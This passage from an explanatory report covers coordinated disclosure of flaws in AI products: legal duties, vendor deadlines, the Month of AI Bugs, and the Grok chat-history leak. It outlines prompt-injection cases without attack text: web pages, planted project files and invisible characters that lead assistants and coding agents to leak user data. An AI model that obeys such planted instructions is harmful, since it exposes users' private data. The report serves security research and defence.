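Longpre and colleagues note that the Act makes coordinated disclosure processes mandatory for software manufacturers. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will need a disclosure policy, a contact address for reports and a process for fixing vulnerabilities without delay. Once a fix is available, they will generally have to publish information about the flaw. National authorities will be able to order corrections and impose fines.

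Even then, the Act will not set a deadline for answering a researcher or require the vendor to accept the researcher's view. It also applies more clearly to software that people install, such as Cursor's editor, than to services they use only through a browser, which are generally outside the Act.

US state laws on frontier AI concern much larger dangers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The term covers events such as deaths or injuries caused by loss of control over a model. The theft of a user's emails would not normally qualify, and the law creates no general duty to answer an outside researcher.

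From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours, and a similar Illinois law will take effect at the start of that year, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Neither law was in force as of 5 December 2026.

A complaint to a regulator is most useful when the researcher has evidence of a real attack or harm. For an unexploited flaw, the researcher can contact a national cybersecurity team instead. EU law requires each member state to designate one such team as an intermediary between researchers and vendors.

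### The press and publication

A company may ignore a researcher for months but answer a journalist, as Cursor did when Dark Reading asked about Mindgard's findings. But Anthropic, Google and GitHub did not answer when Lyons asked about Guan's findings. A researcher who contacts the press should supply the dates of each exchange and the vendor's exact words, so the journalist can check whether the vendor denied the flaw or only refused a reward. The researcher loses control over what the story emphasizes, as happened with the headline about Alt Security's findings.

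Publishing a flaw can make it easier to obtain a CVE. If the vendor denies a flaw that is still private, the researcher may be left with filing a formal dispute. Once the flaw is public, a CVE root must consider whether it should get a CVE if the vendor refuses to assign one or does not respond in time.

But a researcher cannot undo publication, and a bounty programme's confidentiality rules may forbid it. Publishing may also fail to change the vendor's mind, as OX Security found with MCP.

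## How long researchers wait before publishing

Rehberger published his findings about Claude within five days of reporting them, while Mindgard waited 211 days to publish the flaw in Cursor. Researchers choose these periods themselves, often based on deadlines that a few large organisations apply to every vendor. The best known is Google's 90-day deadline. Some open-source maintainers doubt that embargoes still protect anyone, because AI tools help other people find the same flaws. The researcher Michael Bargury argues that most prompt injections should not be embargoed.

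### Three organisations' deadlines

Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which belongs to the security company TrendAI, buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. The table compares CERT/CC's policy with Project Zero's *90+30 policy* and ZDI's *Disclosure Policy*.

| | CERT/CC | Project Zero | ZDI |
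|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 45 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| Start of the clock | Usually the first attempt to contact the vendor | Notice to the vendor | The vendor's response |
| Grounds for more time | The fix requires changing a standard or a core part of an operating system | The vendor will have a fix within 14 more days | Rare cases, at ZDI's discretion |
| Attackers already use the flaw | Probably shorter | 7 days | 30 days if the flaw is critical and an earlier fix was faulty |
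| Vendor never replies | Publishes after 45 days | Publishes after 90 days | May publish after 15 business days |
| Vendor won't fix the flaw | Publishes, with any statement from the vendor | Publishes without waiting for the deadline | Publishes, with workarounds and a summary of the correspondence |

When a vendor meets Project Zero's deadline, the team waits 30 days after the fix before publishing, so that users can install it. If the vendor fixes a flaw on day 47, for example, the team publishes on day 77. The extra month makes less sense for a hosted assistant, which the vendor updates for everyone at once.

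ZDI allows only 30 to 90 days when a vendor's first fix is faulty. A similar rule would suit AI products, whose vendors often respond to a prompt injection with a filter that a reworded attack can bypass. If each rewording started another 120-day wait, the vendor could postpone publication indefinitely.

Project Zero's rule for vendors that refuse to patch a bug is the most relevant to disputes with AI vendors. Once a vendor says it won't issue a patch, the team treats the report as an ordinary bug that anyone may discuss (Google Project Zero, 2019). A vendor therefore cannot call a report invalid and still expect the researcher to keep it secret. The team also marks the report "WontFix" and adds its own assessment of the vendor's answer. Project Zero says this has greatly improved how vendors assess its reports.

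An AI vendor's first refusal may be a triager's mistake. Anthropic reversed its decision about Claude within five days, and Notion's staff had not seen PromptArmor's report. If a researcher publishes within an hour of such a refusal, users are exposed because of an error that one more message might have corrected. An appeal that sets a publication date a week or two ahead would give the vendor time to correct it. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* lists a vendor's denial as a reason to publish early, but also advises against surprising anyone.

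Some researchers set a separate, shorter deadline for a first reply. The security firm RCE Security allows 14 days, and up to 45 if the vendor answers with a good reason for needing more time. Its *Disclosure Policy* states that in 95% of the firm's past cases, a vendor that had not replied within 14 days was unlikely to reply at all. Cursor's security officer replied to Mindgard after a month, but only once Mindgard had asked for a contact on LinkedIn.

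### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

Vendors were often very slow to fix flaws before researchers set deadlines. When the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) introduced a six-month limit, it was waiting for fixes to about 120 reported flaws, some of them three years old, according to CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline*. ZDI later shortened the limit from 180 days to 120. Its *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches* says the change helped reduce the time vendors took.

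Before Project Zero set deadlines, its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (85%) within 90 days and another 238 within the 14-day extension. The other 60 became public without a fix. Project Zero found that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years.

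According to Google Project Zero's public log, *Reporting Transparency*, vendors had closed 57 of that year's reports by 3 November 2026, half of them within 42 days. Six other reports had passed 90 days without a fix, five of them about Google's own Android and Pixel products.

These figures suggest that deadlines help, but they come from organisations that favour deadlines, and there is no comparison group of similar flaws reported without a deadline. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors handle its reports ahead of those that have no deadline. Part of the improvement may therefore come from delaying other researchers' reports, and would shrink if everyone set a deadline. Most of the flaws in the 2026 log are in conventional software such as image decoders, where engineers can usually write a complete fix. Deadlines may achieve less against prompt injection.

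A deadline also has little effect if the finder doesn't enforce it, because a vendor that knows the finder will wait has less reason to hurry. Anthropic uses Claude to find flaws in other people's software and has its own disclosure deadline. The Next Web reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck identified more than 150 of these flaws that had passed the deadline with no update from Anthropic. Anthropic may have good reasons to hold back, since publishing 150 unfixed flaws could overwhelm the people who have to repair them.

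### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025, Rehberger applied such deadlines to many AI tools at once. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts covering 15 named products, most of them coding agents. Every coding agent he had reviewed was vulnerable. According to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), many vendors fixed flaws quickly, some within days, while others ignored his reports for months and a few stopped replying.

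Rehberger gives the dates below in three Embrace The Red posts, *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* (2025), *Hijacking Windsurf* and *Jules Zombie Agent*, and in the slides for *Agentic ProbLLMs*.

| Product | Reported in 2025 | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 26 May | Fixed in 11 days, with a CVE |
| Amazon Q Developer | 5 July | Fixed in 12 days, with an advisory in October but no CVE |
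| Devin | 6 April | Acknowledged, then no answer to questions about a fix for over 120 days |
| Windsurf | 30 May | Acknowledged, then no answer to further questions |
| Google Jules | 1 June | Closed on 13 June as an issue Google was already tracking, with no date for a fix |

Rehberger's closing list omits the number of flaws still unfixed. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) reviewed the first half of the series and found that vendors had not fixed an "alarming number" of the flaws within 90 or 120 days. At least four products had no confirmed fix when Rehberger published: Devin, Windsurf, Jules and the coding agent Cline.

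Willison suggested that vendors had mostly left flaws open where closing them would make the tool much less useful. That is plausible for Devin, which needs a command line and internet access, but less so for Cline, which leaked data through images. Embrace The Red's *Cline* points out that Microsoft had promptly fixed a similar leak in Copilot Chat the year before.

The time between report and publication varied because Rehberger published everything in the same month. He waited 122 days for Devin but only 74 for Jules. CERT/CC observes that conferences often determine when researchers publish, and Rehberger had three talks planned for August. He also had little reason to wait longer on Jules, because Google had not promised a date for the fix. Google had not denied the flaw either, so Project Zero's rule for refusals would not clearly have applied.

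Windsurf seems to have been slow to act despite deadlines and publicity. HiddenLayer, a security company, reported a leak to Windsurf on 1 August and had received no response when it published its *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) on 17 October. Tenable (2025) reminded Windsurf twice in October that it would publish on the 13th. By then Rehberger's posts had been public for weeks. The flaws he had reported in May reappeared in Google's Antigravity in November.

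Google was also slow to deal with a weakness in its Gemini models, which follow instructions written in invisible characters. It first received a report of this in February 2024. According to Rehberger's slides from December 2025, Google had still not addressed the weakness in the model or its API, so applications built on Gemini inherited it.

### The Grok leak

In June 2026, the security company Adversa AI told xAI that a web page could steal a user's chat history from xAI's chatbot, Grok. The user only had to ask Grok to summarise the page, and saw no warning. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) states that the attack still worked on 19 August, the day before publication.

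Adversa reported the flaw in June and published between 51 and 80 days later, depending on the exact date of the report. That is longer than CERT/CC's deadline but shorter than Project Zero's. Adversa said it published so that defenders could add protections and detect attacks. Companies that build their own agents could use its advice, for example by restricting what an agent may do with text from a web page. Ordinary Grok users could not change how Grok worked, but those who heard about the problem could stop asking it about unfamiliar pages.

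Adversa withheld the working attack text but explained the technique, which gave skilled attackers a considerable head start. Adversa also sells protection for AI agents, so it benefited from the attention. Waiting a few more weeks might have spared users some risk if xAI was close to a fix. If xAI had no fix planned, waiting until day 90 would only have delayed the warning.

### Whether every prompt injection needs a private report

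Bargury, a co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, believes that reporting prompt injections privately gives users false comfort. In mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, he argues that blocking one prompt does little, since researchers often find another the same day, and that customers who hear the vendor has "fixed" the problem may stop worrying about it. He would treat these prompts like malware, which security companies share publicly as soon as possible without first reporting each variant to Microsoft or Apple.

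The comparison works poorly for hosted assistants. A company that receives the digital fingerprint of a malicious file can block the file on its own computers, but a ChatGPT user cannot add a filter to OpenAI's servers. Attackers can use a working prompt as soon as it is published, while the user can do little except avoid the feature.

Blocking known prompts may still stop people without much skill. In Pulipaka and colleagues' memory tests, the crude attack rarely worked.

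Bargury makes an exception for flaws in an agent's architecture, which a vendor may have introduced by mistake and can repair. That exception covers many of the disputes over stolen data, including those over OpenAI's macOS app, Claude's Files API and Notion AI. His argument is stronger when a researcher finds new wording for an attack the vendor already knows about and does not intend to prevent. Waiting 90 days for the vendor to block that wording would achieve little, and the researcher can describe the risk without publishing the prompt.

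### The case for shorter embargoes

In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, asked whether long embargoes still made sense. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on the oss-security mailing list, Stanley (2026) worried that AI companies train their models on what users type. If someone discusses a secret flaw with a chatbot, a later model might help another user find it. His projects already limited embargoes to 90 days, but he said they were struggling to manage so many reports in private. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw discovered with AI, and to abandon embargoes for such flaws.

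Dahlman (2026) replied that training data was unlikely to be the main danger. The private lists for sharing unfixed flaws in open-source software allow at most 14 days before publication, far less than it takes to train a large model. He thought even 90 days was probably too short for training data to be a primary concern.

Theft is a more immediate risk than training. In Dragos's experiment, thieves tested some stolen keys within hours. Keeping a flaw's details out of hosted AI services would prevent a leak that fast, but cutting an embargo from 90 days to 14 would not. Stanley similarly suggested writing patches and advisories for embargoed flaws without AI help.

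A better argument for short embargoes is that several people may find the same flaw independently. Tarreau (2026) considers flaws found with AI effectively public, because a determined person could find them by running even a small model several times. He thinks embargoes now leave users exposed while maintainers wait, so he releases fixes promptly and leaves unnecessary details out of the public notes. Coopersmith (2026) reports similar thinking among Linux kernel maintainers.

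The Month of AI Bugs offers some support for this. Two other researchers, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk, had also reported the flaw Rehberger found in GitHub Copilot, and Elad Beber had independently reported one in an Anthropic MCP server. These reports make it harder to assume that only one outsider knows of a flaw, though they don't show that criminals knew, since all of these researchers told the vendor.

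Dahlman wants maintainers to consider how difficult a flaw was to find. A small model on a home computer might find one flaw, while finding another might cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing. He also argues that abandoning embargoes would not get flaws fixed sooner, because AI has reduced the cost of finding flaws faster than the difficulty of repairing them, and maintainers who must treat every report as an emergency will get less done. Yves-Alexis Perez, quoted in Ruano Rincón (2026), objected that Tarreau's quiet fixes hide important security changes from the people who distribute and use the software.

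Some repairs take longer than 90 days. Noma Security reported a leak from Google's Gemini Enterprise in June 2025, and Google resolved it by November, according to SC Media. Anthropic took between three and seven months to add its check on uploads to Cowork. Project Zero has made ten exceptions to its deadlines in more than 2,100 cases. The longest, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors.

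A vendor can often reduce the risk while it redesigns a vulnerable feature by turning that feature off, as Superhuman did. If the full repair will take six months but the vendor could disable the feature tomorrow, the researcher has good reason to withhold details of the attack but less reason to delay a warning.

### How quickly a clue becomes an attack

InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. This weakens embargoes in open-source projects, where a fix may appear in public code before users can install it. Madhavapeddy wants projects to produce and release patches faster.

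Project Zero had already warned that publishing a fix usually discloses the flaw, even if the developers don't label the code change as security-related. Attackers could study such fixes before AI agents existed, but they needed more skill and time.

Attackers are exploiting flaws sooner after disclosure, though most flaws are still never exploited. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026. Among exploited flaws, the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack was 80 days, down from 120 a year earlier. But of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI's help, only 14 (1.3%) had a confirmed attack, about the same share as for vulnerabilities in general. These counts exclude unnoticed attacks, which may be common for hosted assistants because the evidence is often in the vendor's private logs.

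Madhavapeddy's argument therefore applies most strongly to software with public code, such as the component behind Claude Code's sandbox. Its developers should release a fix as soon as the code change is visible and tell users to install it. A fix on OpenAI's servers gives outsiders no code to study, so the details can stay private for longer without the same risk. The main reason for caution in both cases is that some users cannot update immediately, and publishing faster does not make their employer or software supplier install the fix sooner.

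### What to publish early and what can wait

Researchers can warn people about a flaw without publishing everything they know. When CERT introduced its 45-day deadline, it said it would describe unfixed flaws but keep withholding code that exploited them, according to Government Technology. Users mainly need to know which product is affected, what an attacker could do and how to avoid it, while the text or code that makes the attack work is more useful to attackers.

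| Product | A warning users can act on | Details that can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor on Windows | Open unfamiliar projects only in a disposable virtual machine | The name and location of the planted file |
| Claude | Turn off network access before working with private files | The planted text and the upload code |
| Devin | Keep valuable passwords out of the agent's reach | The planted text |
| Grok | Don't ask it to summarise unfamiliar pages | The attack text and the technique behind it |

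Researchers have already used parts of this approach. Mindgard recommended virtual machines when it disclosed the Cursor flaw, but it also published the details. Rehberger removed the working text from his first Windsurf post because the flaw was still open. His *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* (Embrace The Red, 2025) recommended restricting internet access by default and blocking images from untrusted sites, though some of these changes were up to Devin's maker.

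Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero names the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. The team keeps the technical details private until the usual date. The aim is to alert companies that build on the affected software, so they can prepare to pass the fix on to their own customers.

CERT/CC advises against this kind of partial release: "Don't tease." In its experience, a skilled person who learns that a particular feature has a flaw can often find it. AI agents presumably make this easier. The risk depends on how much the warning reveals. A typical entry in Project Zero's log, "Apple, Image Codecs", covers a large amount of code in which the flaw could be. A warning that Cursor runs a stranger's program when someone opens a folder would tell an attacker much more. For a flaw that simple, the researcher should give the vendor a short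 time to respond before publishing even the warning.

Withholding the attack also makes a claim harder to check. Readers of Adversa's post could not test Grok themselves, and a vendor could dismiss a warning that lacked evidence. So a researcher can give the full demonstration to CERT/CC or another independent expert, who can confirm publicly that it works.

Once the vendor has fixed the flaw, publishing the details lets other people test the repair and look for the same mistake elsewhere. If the vendor refuses to fix it, the researcher has to weigh the benefit of publishing against the risk to people who still use the product. Explaining the design mistake may be enough to help other developers avoid it, even if the researcher never publishes the text that made the attack work.
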